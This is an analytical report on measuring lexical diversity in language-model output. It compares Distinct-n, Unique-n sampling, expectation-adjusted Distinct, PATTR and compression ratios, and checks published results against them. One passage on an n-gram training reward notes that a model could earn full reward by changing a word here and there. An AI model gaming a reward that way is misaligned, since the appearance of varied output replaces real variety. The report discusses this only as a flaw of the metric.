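Papers also use the names differently. *The GEM Benchmark* uses "Distinct-n" for the usual ratio and "Unique-n" for the number of n-grams that occur exactly once in the entire output. The ferry passage near the start of this report has a Unique-1 of 0.65 if the name means the ratio and 9 if it means the count. The two are easy to tell apart when the count is in the thousands.

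Other variants are harder to spot because they also run from 0 to 1. The most common difference is between per-text and pooled scores. *DialogWAE* (2018), a paper on a chatbot model of the same name, prints both, calling them intra-dist and inter-dist. On one dataset a standard recurrent model, HRED, has a Distinct-1 of 0.813 within responses and 0.081 across them. The rankings differ too:

| Model | Within responses | Across responses | Average length |
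|---|---|---|---|
| VHRED | 0.881 | 0.110 | 8.7 |
| HRED | 0.813 | 0.081 | 12.1 |
| DialogWAE-GMP | 0.713 | 0.333 | 15.2 |

VHRED, a variant of HRED, is the most varied of the three within a response, and DialogWAE-GMP is the least. DialogWAE-GMP is by far the most varied across responses. VHRED also gives the shortest replies, which probably explains some of its lead within responses.

In the same table, HRED's Distinct-2 within responses is 0.452, little more than half its Distinct-1. The ordinary formula should not give so low a score for replies averaging 12 words. Each new word after the first adds a new bigram, so the number of different bigrams in a reply can be at most one lower than the number of different words. The bigram score must follow some other rule, perhaps one that gives very short replies a zero.

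*A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI* (2025) applies the same two measures to prompts for image generators. It considers the pooled score the more robust measure of a dataset's variety, and recommends plotting the distribution of per-text scores, which would show whether a few very repetitive prompts are lowering the average.

A third possibility is to remove duplicates within each output before pooling. The numerator stays the same, since an n-gram counts once in either case, but the denominator no longer includes repeats within an output, so the score doesn't reflect them. The earlier outputs "rain, rain, rain and more rain" and "snow on snow on snow again" have a pooled TTR of 0.5. Removing duplicates first leaves only six tokens in the denominator, which raises the score to 1.

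*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) uses a further variant, which scores one response against the others. It divides the number of different n-grams found only in that response by the total number of n-grams in it. For the first harbour sentence, compared with the second, this gives 2 ÷ 6 = 0.33 with unigrams, 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6 with bigrams and 3 ÷ 3 = 1 with 4-grams. The paper used the 4-gram version, multiplied by a quality score, as a training reward and compared it with a reward based on a trained classifier that sorts responses into groups. The two rewards led to responses of similar quality, but the n-gram reward led to less diversity on NoveltyBench, a test of how varied a model's answers are. One possible reason is that a model can get the full 4-gram reward by changing a word here and there, as in the harbour sentences.

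## Unique-n on a fixed sample of 40,000 n-grams, 2024 to 2025

Unique-n scores from different papers are rarely comparable, so Guo and colleagues tested six language models with the same procedure on five writing tasks. Their benchmark went online in December 2024, and a journal published it in November 2025. They draw 40,000 n-grams at random from everything a model wrote for a task, so that every score is based on the same number. This removes most of the effect of length, but the score then reflects very little of the repetition within a single output.

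### From 10,000 outputs to one score

Guo and colleagues give models five tasks. In the one they consider least creative, the model reads 128 tokens of Wikipedia and writes the next 128. In the others, it translates French news sentences into English, summarizes a BBC article, writes the last line of an everyday dialogue, or continues a story from a prompt posted on Reddit's WritingPrompts forum. The instructions are short ("Continue the following story") so that their wording has little influence on the output.

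The six models are Llama 3.1, Mistral, OLMo, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Falcon, each in the version closest to 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Guo and colleagues give release dates from May 2023 to September 2024, so the newest model is more than two years old. All six were small even when they came out.

For one model and one task, the procedure has five steps:

1. The model writes one output for each of 10,000 randomly chosen inputs.
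2. For each n from 1 to 3, a program collects the n-grams of all 10,000 outputs in one pool.
3. It draws 40,000 n-grams at random from each pool.
4. It counts the different n-grams in each draw and divides by 40,000.
5. It averages the three ratios. Scores appear on a scale of 0 to 100.

The baseline comes from applying the same steps to human-written texts for the same inputs. The paper describes the third step as choosing "40K samples", which must mean n-grams, because each task has only 10,000 outputs.

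Guo and colleagues don't state how they split text into words, whether n-grams can run from the end of one output into the next, or whether they draw the sample with or without replacement. They took their preprocessing from *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, which deleted punctuation before counting and measured length in words. The tokens are therefore probably words without punctuation, but neither paper specifies whether *The* and *the* are one type. Anyone reproducing a score would need to check the code for all three details. Comparisons between models within the benchmark are much safer, because the same rules presumably apply to all of them.

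The models also share their generation settings, which the paper gives as nucleus sampling with t = 0.6 and top-k sampling with k = 0.9. These settings seem to be mislabeled. The 0.6 is the temperature, which controls how often a model picks less probable tokens. A top-k cutoff has to be a whole number, so 0.9 is probably the cutoff for nucleus sampling.

### Why the score is pooled

A moving average would also have controlled for length, but Guo and colleagues preferred a pooled score because they were interested in variety across inputs and because, as Bestgen points out, a moving window can miss repeats that are far apart.

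A model that answered every prompt with the ferry passage from the first section would have an average score of 0.812 per output. Its pooled score would be about 0.0004, because a sample of 40,000 n-grams would contain at most 17 different ones for any n.

Current models show a milder form of the same split. *SlopBench* (2026) ranks models by how repetitive their writing is, and one of its measures is MTLD, which is computed from runs of consecutive words within a text. Mistral Large was in the middle of the field on MTLD but scored 91.2 on repeated openers, a habit that a reader of any single output might not notice.

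### What 40,000 draws can detect

If the 10,000 stories average 200 words, the pool holds 2 million unigrams. The 40,000 the program draws are 2% of them, or an average of four words per story. If a story uses an unusual phrase twice, the chance that both copies enter the sample is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. If all 10,000 stories did this, each with its own phrase, the sample would contain about four repeats among 40,000 n-grams.

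Even severe looping barely lowers Unique-n on the pooled sample. Suppose a model responds to each prompt with one 20-word sentence repeated ten times, and no two of its sentences share a trigram. Each output has 20 different trigrams out of 198, so its own trigram ratio is 0.10. The pooled sample includes only about four trigrams from each output, and these usually differ from one another, so the pooled ratio is about 0.92, close to the maximum of 1.

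Repetition across outputs has a much larger effect because the copies add up over the whole pool. The table gives the expected result for an n-gram by how many times it occurs in a pool of 2 million. The first copy in the sample counts as a new type, and every later copy lowers the ratio.

| Occurrences in the pool | Expected copies in the sample | Expected repeats in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.0004 |
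| 10 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 19 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 199 |

A trigram that appears in one story out of 100 adds about one repeat among the 40,000 trigrams. One that appears in every story adds 199, which lowers the trigram ratio by 0.005. The words and bigrams within a repeated trigram also repeat. If the words occur nowhere else, a three-word phrase that appears in every story adds about 1,200 repeats among the 120,000 n-grams behind the average, which lowers the average by about one point on the scale of 100.

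Drawing the sample adds little noise. Replacing one drawn n-gram with another changes the number of different n-grams by at most one, so with 40,000 independent draws the standard deviation of each count is at most 100, or 0.25 percentage points. Averaging three separate samples lowers this limit to about 0.14 points. These limits do not include the variation from having the model generate its outputs again.

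The noise from random sampling is avoidable because an exact formula gives the expected number of unique n-grams in the sample. HD-D uses the same formula, here applied to a pool of outputs and a sample of 40,000 n-grams instead of the 42 words that the LexicalRichness software package uses by default. Like HD-D, the score measures diversity at one sample size, and the ranking of two models could reverse at another.

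Human stories from the same Reddit forum show how much sample size affects the score. *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* scored them on a pool of roughly 2.25 million words and found ratios of 2.23% for words, 30.5% for bigrams and 70.6% for trigrams, an average of 34.4%. Human stories from that forum score 59.04 in the benchmark, which counts about 1/56 as many n-grams.

### Length after sampling

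Without the fixed sample, a model that wrote four times as much as another in the same style would have a unigram ratio about 27% lower, assuming the exponent of 0.77 from Mann's freshmen. The gap would probably be larger in pools of millions of words, where vocabulary grows more slowly. Sampling removes this difference because the denominator is 40,000 for both models, but length still affects which n-grams are in the pool.

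Suppose two models begin every story with the same ten-word sentence, but one writes 100-word stories and the other writes 400-word stories. The sentence supplies 8 of the 98 trigrams in a short story and 8 of the 398 in a long one. If nothing else recurs, the trigram ratio is 0.919 for the first model and 0.980 for the second, so the same repetition lowers the ratio about four times as much for the model that writes shorter stories.

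Longer outputs also have more weight within one model's score. A 600-word story supplies about three times as many n-grams as a 200-word story. A two-word reply, such as "Of course", contains no trigrams, so it has no effect on the trigram score.

The share of the text that enters the sample differs even more between tasks. *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* reports an average of 389 tokens for the human stories and 28 for the human summaries. The other two rows below use invented lengths for comparison. The last column shows the highest unigram ratio a pool could reach if the program sampled with replacement.

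| Average output | Unigrams in the pool | Share in the sample | Chance of drawing both copies | Highest ratio with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 389 tokens (human stories) | 3,890,000 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.995 |
| 200 | 2,000,000 | 2% | 0.04% | 0.990 |
| 28 tokens (human summaries) | 280,000 | 14% | 2% | 0.932 |
| 12 | 120,000 | 33% | 11% | 0.850 |

Drawing with replacement hardly affects the score for stories, because the program almost never draws the same token twice. For replies of 12 words, it would lower the score by up to 15% even if no word recurred, and the drop would be smaller for a model with longer replies. Bestgen found this flaw in an index based on random samples of 50 words. Drawing without replacement removes this effect, but the program would still be more likely to draw both copies of a repeated word from a short output than from a long one, so the score reflects more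 of the repetition within short outputs.

### Stories, summaries and dialogue

Guo and colleagues report that human stories scored 59.04 and the six models' stories scored between 52.28 and 56.90, which is 2.1 to 6.8 points lower. Of 120,000 sampled n-grams, about 70,800 were distinct in the human stories, compared with 62,700 to 68,300 in the models' stories. Random sampling variation is far too small to explain the gap. Adding two to seven stock phrases of three unusual words to every 200-word story would lower a model's score by about the same amount.

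The average doesn't show whether the models use fewer words or more stock phrases, but it allows a rough estimate. Miller's 44,000 words of newspaper English had a type-token ratio of 0.136. If the human stories have a similar unigram ratio, a model that used half as many distinct words in the sample would average only about 2.3 points lower. A gap of 6.8 points must then come mostly from bigrams and trigrams, so the weakest model probably reuses phrasing much more than the human writers do. The estimate is rough because the words in the benchmark's sample come from thousands of different stories.

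On summaries and dialogue, most models scored above the human texts. For dialogue, Guo and colleagues attribute this to the human conversations, which come from DailyDialog, a collection written for people learning English, and stick to everyday subjects. The models often steer the conversation towards more complex topics. The human dialogue also had the lowest lexical diversity of any human text in the benchmark. The explanation is convincing, so a score above the human one doesn't show that a model writes better dialogue. It may only show that the model's replies didn't match the level of the conversation.

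Guo and colleagues have no such explanation for the summaries. One possible explanation is length. The human summaries average 28 tokens, often a single sentence, and a model that writes a longer summary can include more of the article's names and details, which are mostly rare words. Sampling a fixed number of n-grams cannot correct for this, because the longer summaries contain different material.

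Guo and colleagues argue that models with less pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, have lower lexical diversity. Falcon was trained on 1.5 trillion tokens and OLMo on 2.7 trillion, compared with 15 trillion for Llama 3.1. But in their own results, OLMo scored higher than Llama 3.1 on four of the five tasks. They also suggest that stricter filtering of the training data reduces diversity in stories. Qwen2.5, whose developers filtered only for quality, scored well above Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and OLMo, whose developers also filtered for privacy and safety. The six models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of filtering.

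### Syntax, meaning and quality

The benchmark also measures syntactic and semantic diversity. For syntactic diversity, a program turns each sentence into a tree of grammatical relations. For semantic diversity, another program turns each sentence into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. Each score is the average distance between pairs of trees or pairs of lists.

Lexical diversity correlated at 0.13 with syntactic diversity and −0.14 with semantic diversity, while the latter two correlated at 0.55 with each other. Guo and colleagues conclude that vocabulary is independent of grammar and meaning. If each data point is one model on one task, there are only 30 points, and any correlation weaker than about 0.36 could be chance. The correlations also partly reflect differences between kinds of text, since human dialogue has the lowest lexical diversity and the highest syntactic diversity.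 They still rule out using Unique-n as a stand-in for syntactic or semantic diversity.

The models' stories also use a narrower range of sentence structures than human stories, a difference that counting words would not show. Guo and colleagues found that Llama's stories covered 35% of the human sentence structures, Gemma's 38%, OLMo's 39%, Mistral's 66%, and Falcon's and Qwen's 75% each. Almost every structure in the models' stories, 99% or more, fell within the human range. The models overuse some patterns, including phrases like "her voice soft" and "its feathers stained with blood".

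Lexical diversity correlated with quality scores in the benchmark, but those scores came from automatic measures that agree only weakly with human judges on tasks like storytelling. Guo and colleagues also read outputs from all the models to confirm that they were coherent. This check was necessary because a text can score very well on Unique-n without making sense, as one of the benchmark's experiments showed.

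### Training, temperature and model size

For that experiment, Guo and colleagues gave the story task to copies of OLMo from different points in its pretraining. OLMo was the only one of the six models whose developers had released such copies. The untrained model scored extremely high because it produces random tokens. For example, if a program picks 40,000 words at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, all equally likely, about 27,500 of them, or 69%, will be different words. Almost every bigram and trigram will be unique, so the average across the three lengths will be about 90%, more than 30 points above the human stories.

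By the first checkpoint, after 2 billion tokens, the score had dropped sharply. It then rose slowly and was still rising when pretraining ended. The early fall reflects the model learning which words are common, and the later rise is more likely to reflect real vocabulary. A barely trained model and a well-trained one can therefore get the same score, and only a quality check can distinguish them. Syntactic diversity also fell early, while semantic diversity rose from the start, and both soon levelled off.

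After pretraining, developers usually tune a model to follow instructions. OLMo's developers did this in two stages. The model first learned from example answers, and none of the three scores changed much. It then learned from pairs of answers in which one was marked as better, and lexical diversity rose while syntactic diversity fell. Guo and colleagues compared the tuned and untuned versions of all six models and again found higher lexical and lower syntactic diversity after tuning, along with lower semantic diversity. Other researchers found that tuning reduced lexical diversity, and *Mind the Gap* (2025) lists four studies, including the one by Kirk and colleagues, in which tuned models gave less diverse outputs.

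Lexical diversity rose clearly with temperature. A higher temperature makes the probabilities a model assigns to candidate tokens more equal, so rarer words come up more often. The stories' relevance to their prompts fell only slightly, and semantic diversity showed no consistent trend. Most models kept the same rank at every temperature, so Guo and colleagues used a single setting of 0.6 in the rest of the benchmark. A published Unique-n score is hard to interpret without the temperature, because the same model could score higher at 0.9 than at 0.6.

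Asking for variety had much less effect. When Guo and colleagues added "and be as creative as possible" to the instruction, none of the three scores changed much. They take this as a sign that the wording habits come from the model and depend little on the prompt, though they tried only one alternative prompt.

In versions of Qwen2.5 from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, lexical diversity rose steadily with size, semantic diversity stayed the same, and syntactic diversity peaked at 7 billion parameters and then declined. Quantizing each version to store its parameters in 4 bits instead of 16, which makes models cheaper to run, reduced lexical diversity, especially in the smaller models, and had no effect on semantic diversity. Researchers who compare two models should therefore check that both ran at the same precision, because part of a difference in Unique-n could come from quantization.

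All of these experiments used the story task, and Guo and colleagues warn against generalizing from them to other kinds of writing.

### Newer models

Later studies differ on whether newer models have closed the gap with human writers. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compared news text written by people with news text from two generations of models. The instruction-tuned models from 2025 wrote longer sentences than the people and the older models, but with less varied vocabulary and grammar. In the benchmark, by contrast, tuning increased lexical diversity, though the benchmark tested stories and compared versions of the same model.

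*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared the similarity of plots among human stories from a Reddit forum with that among stories ten models wrote from the same forum's prompts. The models included some of the strongest at the time. People and automatic judges both rated the models' stories as more similar to one another than the human stories were. Neither raising the temperature nor telling the models what to avoid solved the problem. This fits the benchmark's finding that temperature changes the words of a story much more than its meaning.

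*SlopBench* found the opposite, with every model scoring a higher MTLD than the human texts in every domain (72 comparisons). Some of the gap may come from length, because MTLD needs at least 20 tokens and many of the human messages were too short to score. The fairest comparison is email, where the human messages had a median of 90 words and the models received similar length limits. The human emails scored 101.5, and the models ranged from 107.3 (GPT-5.4 Mini) to 149.8 (Grok 4.5).

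The email result is consistent with the benchmark's result for stories because MTLD measures how soon words recur within one text, while Unique-n on 40,000 n-grams from 10,000 outputs mostly measures how much the outputs have in common. A model can score high on MTLD and low on Unique-n if it rarely repeats itself within an email but writes the same email to everyone.

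## Other ways to control for length in model output, 2022 to 2026

Drawing 40,000 n-grams works when a model has written thousands of outputs, but not for a single response or for ten answers to one prompt, which together may contain only a few thousand words. For such small samples, researchers usually cut the texts to equal length, change the ratio's denominator, or replace the ratio with a measure of how much a file compressor shrinks the text.

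### Cutting every text to the same length

Truncation is the simplest of these. *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* used it to compare six generations of a small language model, OPT-350M. The first generation learned from human texts, and each later one learned only from the output of the generation before it. The researchers kept the first 20 words of each news summary, the first 50 of each scientific abstract and the first 150 of each story. They then computed pooled ratios, given here as percentages:

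| | Human | Generation 1 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, TTR | 7.36 | 5.99 | 3.66 |
| Summaries, Distinct-3 | 81.1 | 68.5 | 49.2 |
| Abstracts, TTR | 3.09 | 2.06 | 1.69 |
| Abstracts, Distinct-3 | 75.0 | 48.3 | 29.5 |
| Stories, TTR | 2.23 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Stories, Distinct-3 | 70.6 | 44.2 | 38.6 |

Length explains little of the fall in TTR within a row. Truncation can't lengthen texts that are already short, so the summaries still differed slightly in length, averaging 18.2 words in the first generation and 19.7 in the sixth. That 8% increase would lower the TTR by at most 4%, but the TTR fell by 39%.

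Rows for different tasks are not comparable because the pools differ in size. After the cut, the human stories total about 2.25 million words, the summaries 218,000 and the abstracts 105,000. The abstracts are less varied than the summaries despite having about half as many words, probably because they all come from papers on computational linguistics.

Truncation discards all text after the cut. The human stories averaged 389 tokens, so the count left out most of a typical story, including its ending. This matters most when flaws in a model's output appear late. To illustrate the decline, the paper prints one abstract as successive generations wrote it. The fifth generation's version starts with about 50 words of ordinary prose, followed by five links to code and data in a row. The 50-word cut falls just before the first link, so the lexical scores for that abstract miss the repetition it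 was chosen to show.

Truncation also gives more weight to stock openings, which lower the score of a short text more than that of a long one.

### Expectation-adjusted Distinct

*Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* proposes expectation-adjusted Distinct (EAD), which keeps all the text. EAD divides the number of different words, N, by the number expected in a text of the same length, instead of by the number of tokens, C.

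The difficulty is working out what to expect. The true expectation depends on how likely each word is to be missing from the whole set of replies, which is hard to calculate for a language model. The researchers used a simpler case, in which every word in a vocabulary of V words is equally likely at every position. (V here is the size of the vocabulary, not the number of types as in the Herdan-Heaps law.) The derivation is short:

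1. One token misses a given word with probability (V − 1) ÷ V.
2. All C tokens miss it with probability ((V − 1) ÷ V)ᶜ.
3. The word therefore appears at least once with probability 1 − ((V − 1) ÷ V)ᶜ.
4. Adding this up over all V words gives the expected number of different words.

EAD = N ÷ (V × [1 − ((V − 1) ÷ V)ᶜ])

This divisor is the formula given earlier for drawing words from a bag, with every probability set to 1 ÷ V. Equal probabilities give the highest average number of different words that random drawing can produce. The researchers assumed that the count in real text grows roughly in proportion to this maximum.

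The weak point is the assumption that all words are equally likely. In real text, *the* recurs within a sentence or two, but a uniform draw repeats few words while the text is much shorter than the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and 10,000 tokens, the uniform draw gives about 9,516 different words, so dividing by that number instead of 10,000 raises the score by 5%.

The size of the adjustment depends only on the ratio of C to V. The table compares the factor by which EAD multiplies the plain TTR with the factor that would keep the TTR constant if vocabulary grew along the curve that Fontanelli and Li fitted to *War and Peace*.

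| Tokens | V = 30,522 | V = 100,000 | Bigrams, V = 100,000² | Needed for words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.17 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 2.1 |
| 100,000 | 3.40 | 1.58 | 1.00 | 5.6 |

Between 1,000 and 10,000 words, the novel's ratio falls by about half, and EAD corrects for very little of that fall with either vocabulary. For bigrams, the natural vocabulary is every possible pair of words, or 100,000 squared (10 billion). At 10,000 bigrams the adjustment is about 0.00005%, so EAD is almost equal to Distinct-2.

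### Why the original evidence looked good

The researchers did have evidence that EAD works, and the table suggests why. They set V to 30,522, the vocabulary size of the language model BERT. With that V, the multiplier grows by a factor of 2.9 between 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, which roughly offsets the 2.7-fold fall in the *War and Peace* curve.

Their experiments fall in that range. To test the effect of length, they drew sets of 2,000 sentences from film subtitles, with every sentence in a set the same length, so a set of ten-token sentences has 20,000 tokens. Plain Distinct fell sharply as the sentences got longer, while EAD stayed about level. They also scored ten chatbot systems on two collections of dialogue, where each system's pooled replies totaled 48,000 to 92,000 tokens.

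Outside that range, EAD changes with length. In small pools it falls as length grows, like the plain ratio. In very large pools the divisor levels off near V, so the score approaches N ÷ V and rises with each new distinct word. The paper derives this limit but doesn't discuss the resulting bias.

The researchers also asked crowdworkers to rate the variety of the ten systems' replies. For each system, the workers saw 100 groups of 15 replies. EAD agreed with the ratings better than Distinct on every statistic:

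| Correlation with human ratings | Distinct | EAD |
|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog, Pearson | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| DailyDialog, Spearman | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| DailyDialog, Kendall | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| OpenSubtitles, Pearson | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| OpenSubtitles, Spearman | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| OpenSubtitles, Kendall | 0.51 | 0.56 |

Ten systems are too few to separate correlations this close, and much of their strength comes from one system. AdaLab, which gave the longest replies on DailyDialog, also got the highest rating and by far the highest EAD. Without it, the Pearson correlations on DailyDialog fall to 0.40 for EAD and 0.34 for Distinct.

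The average length of a system's replies alone correlates with the DailyDialog ratings at 0.62, so any change that favours longer replies would have improved agreement with those ratings. The instructions also favoured such a change, because they told workers to judge whether a sentence was diverse for its length and not to count different words. On OpenSubtitles, length has no correlation with the ratings, and EAD still came out slightly ahead.

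The paper reports one failure, on Twitter data, where EAD declined as texts got longer. It attributes this to the site's length limit, which makes people pack more into short messages. It recommends plotting EAD against length on the training data before relying on the metric. The later papers described below would have benefited from this check.

### Different vocabularies, different scores

According to *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, the exact vocabulary size hardly matters once it passes about 30,000. That is true for short texts, but only because the adjustment itself hardly matters there. At the sizes in the paper's own experiments, the choice changes the score a great deal. One of the ten systems, FL, produced about 85,600 tokens on OpenSubtitles, of which some 2,730 were different words:

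| Vocabulary size | Score for the same replies |
|---|---|
| 30,522 (BERT) | 9.5% |
| 50,000 | 6.7% |
| 100,000 | 4.7% |
| 200,000 | 3.9% |
| No adjustment (plain Distinct) | 3.2% |

Current models have vocabularies of very different sizes, so two papers that each use "the tokenizer's vocabulary" can report very different scores for the same text.

Recent papers use different values of V, and most apply EAD to far less text than the paper that introduced it did. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) sets V to the tokenizer's vocabulary size raised to the power n, as does *Beyond Surface Alignment*, a dissertation that includes a chapter on the same work. This is the logical choice for n-grams, but it removes the length adjustment for n-grams longer than one word.

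Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, use the plain vocabulary size as V for runs of every length from one word to five. The smaller V makes the adjustment larger, but the formula no longer describes n-grams. If a model writes 16 stories of 1,000 words and no five-word run recurs, there are about 16,000 different runs. With a vocabulary of 100,000, the divisor is about 14,800, so the score would be 1.08, but the researchers cap it at 1.

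They scored 16 answers to each prompt. For 16 summaries of 60 words, the adjustment would be about half a percent, so their EAD is essentially an average of plain Distinct-1 to Distinct-5 and is affected by length in the same way. Their main lexical finding is that EAD held steady or rose as developers tuned the model Olmo 3, while the answers became much more alike in meaning. On creative writing, EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80. An average of 0.23 over all five sizes means that even five-word runs recurred heavily, so the untuned model was probably stuck in loops. Tuning may have raised the score mainly by stopping the loops, without widening the vocabulary.

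*Denoising Time Matters* (2026) counts V from the evaluated outputs, separately for each n, so the divisor depends on what else is in the evaluation. If the count covers all the methods under comparison, adding a method changes every other method's score. The adjustment is small because the paper scores each prompt's answers separately. For example, five answers of 256 tokens contain 1,280 tokens, and if the whole evaluation contained 10,000 different ones, EAD would be 7% above plain Distinct-1.

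Two papers apply EAD to single texts. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) calls it a "length-independent measure of lexical richness". For a 500-word response and BERT's vocabulary, EAD's adjustment is 0.8%, but the TTR would be about 31% lower at 500 words than at 100 if it behaved as it did for Mann's freshmen. *Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing* (2026) uses the bigram version, EAD-2, to compare real and synthetic passages from papers' related-work sections. The passages are so short that EAD-2 is practically the same as Distinct-2. The paper also reports MATTR, which does control for length.

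### A penalty for missing the target length

*A Penalty Goes a Long Way* (Deshpande, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2025) deals with differences in length caused by the prompt. Developers often vary the prompt to get more varied training data from a model, and this also changes how long the answers are. A diversity measure that favours short texts can then pick short answers over more varied ones.

Seven small models wrote scripts for short videos. Each prompt combined one of 120 topics, one of 10 styles (such as a funny tutorial for teenagers) and zero to nine formatting instructions, which made 12,000 scripts per model. The instructions had a large effect on length. The three Llama models wrote their shortest scripts when given about four instructions, probably because the third instruction limits each scene to 30 words and the fourth limits the script to five scenes. These scripts also had the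 highest TTR.

Their remedy is the penalty-adjusted type-token ratio (PATTR). The user chooses a target length, T, and the formula adds the distance from the target to the divisor:

PATTR = types ÷ (L + |L − T|)

where L is the length of the text in words. What this does depends on which side of the target a text falls.

If L is below T, the distance is T − L, so the divisor is L + (T − L) = T, and PATTR is the number of types divided by a constant. A longer text nearly always has more types, so PATTR goes up with length until the text reaches the target.

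If L is above T, the distance is L − T and the divisor is 2L − T. Each extra word adds two to the divisor and at most one to the number of types, so PATTR falls with length, and faster than the TTR does.

Suppose one writer's vocabulary always grows like that of Mann's freshmen, and the target is 400 words:

| Length | Types | TTR | PATTR (target 400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 122 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
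| 400 | 207 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 600 | 283 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| 800 | 353 | 0.44 | 0.29 |

For the same writer, PATTR nearly halves if the text is 200 words shorter than the target length and drops by a third if it is 200 words longer. Two competent models seldom differ that much in vocabulary, so the score mostly measures how close a text comes to the target.

The same algebra explains a result that Deshpande and colleagues present as a strength. For scripts by Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between PATTR and length was −0.42 with a target of 100 words, 0.03 with a target of 275 and 0.91 with a target of 400. Half of this model's scripts were between 230 and 357 words long, and the median was 285. With a target of 100, more than three quarters of the scripts were over the target, where PATTR falls with length. With a target of 400, more than three quarters were under it, where PATTR is a count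 of types and so rises with length. A target of 275 splits the scripts roughly in half, and the two trends cancel. The correlation is then near zero even though scripts on both sides of the target still lose points for their length.

### How often each measure picks a short script

Deshpande and colleagues also tested whether the measures favour short scripts. For each group of ten scripts that a model wrote for the same topic and instructions, they picked the one with the best score and checked whether its length was at or below the group's 25th percentile. Each model had 1,200 groups. The other measures were MATTR with a window of 32 words and the compression ratio of the first 128 words, which records how far a file compressor can shrink them. The table gives the percentage of groups in which the best-scoring script was that short.

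| Model | Median length | Compression | MATTR | PATTR, 200 | PATTR, 400 | PATTR, 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 130 | 67.3 | 38.3 | 28.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 181 | 52.8 | 37.6 | 29.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 285 | 37.2 | 20.2 | 64.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 337 | 52.0 | 7.5 | 40.7 | 7.8 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 588 | 74.1 | 7.2 | 41.4 | 28.3 | 11.8 |
| Phi-3 medium | 396 | 43.5 | 42.6 | 90.0 | 20.8 | 1.9 |
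| Phi-3 mini | 259 | 48.3 | 37.7 | 49.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Three of every ten scripts are normally at or below the 25th percentile for length, so a measure that ignored length would pick a short one about 30% of the time. Deshpande and colleagues interpret a low percentage as robustness to length, but a rate of 0.6% is a strong preference for long scripts. With a target of 200, PATTR has the opposite bias for Phi-3 medium, whose scripts are nearly all far over 200 words. It picks a short one 90% of the time.

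By the 30% standard, MATTR does best on average, at 27%, but ranges from 7% to 43% between models. The compression ratio averages 54% and favours short scripts.

PATTR looks stronger in their main application, which is picking the most varied scripts from a large set. For each model, they selected the ten highest-scoring scripts with each metric and measured how similar the ten were to one another. With no limit on length, PATTR's selections were usually less similar than MATTR's. But the comparison is uneven because the selected scripts differed in length. For Llama 3.1 8B, PATTR's picks were on average 94 words longer than MATTR's when the target was 100 words, and 275 words longer when the target was 275. MATTR's picks must have been only a few words long. Some outputs broke off after a word or two, and a text of five different words has a TTR of 1, the maximum.

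Anyone filtering scripts would first discard those of the wrong length. When Deshpande and colleagues kept only scripts of 350 to 450 words, PATTR's advantage almost disappeared. The unique-n-gram ratios for runs of one to four words summed to 3.66 for MATTR's top ten, 3.65 for PATTR's and 3.53 for the compression ratio's. PATTR did slightly better than MATTR on the variety of grammatical patterns. Across four similarity scores and four length limits, PATTR's top ten were less similar than both rivals' in 14 of 16 cases.

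PATTR is convenient when a task has a known length, because one formula handles both length and vocabulary. Applying a length limit and then MATTR does nearly the same job and keeps the two separate. Deshpande and colleagues acknowledge that PATTR is harder to apply to open-ended tasks, where the right length is unknown, and that they didn't compare it with human judgments.

### Compression ratio

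*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* uses a compression ratio instead of a type count. It joins all of a model's outputs into one file, compresses it with the standard tool gzip, and divides the original size by the compressed size. Gzip replaces a string of characters that appeared recently with a short pointer to the earlier copy, so repetitive text shrinks more and gets a higher ratio.

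The method is fast, counts repeated phrases of any length, and doesn't require a definition of a word. The paper doesn't mention that gzip looks back only about 32,000 characters, or some 5,500 English words. In a file of 500 summaries of 55 words each, it can match a phrase with one from the previous hundred summaries but not with one from the beginning of the file, so the result depends a little on the order of the outputs.

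The paper compares the compression ratio with eight other scores on summaries of news articles by six models. The compression ratio, the sum of unique-n-gram ratios, MATTR and HD-D all ranked the models in the same order, from StableLM (most repetitive) to GPT-4 (least). The paper concludes that the compression ratio can stand in for the whole type-token family.

It also reports that every score in that family correlates strongly with length. For MATTR and HD-D, the evidence is weaker than it sounds. A correlation across models can't distinguish a biased measure from a model that writes long summaries and also repeats itself. The journalists' articles and their first three sentences, which showed the length effect on the n-gram sum, give a cleaner comparison for the other scores too:

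| | First three sentences | Whole article | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of unique-n-gram ratios | 3.041 | 2.637 | −13% |
| Compression ratio | 2.369 | 2.615 | +10% |
| MATTR | 0.856 | 0.837 | −2% |
| HD-D | 0.892 | 0.896 | +0.4% |

A sixfold difference in length barely changes MATTR and HD-D. It changes the compression ratio almost as much as it changes the uncorrected n-gram sum, and the whole articles look more repetitive than the summaries written by five of the six models.

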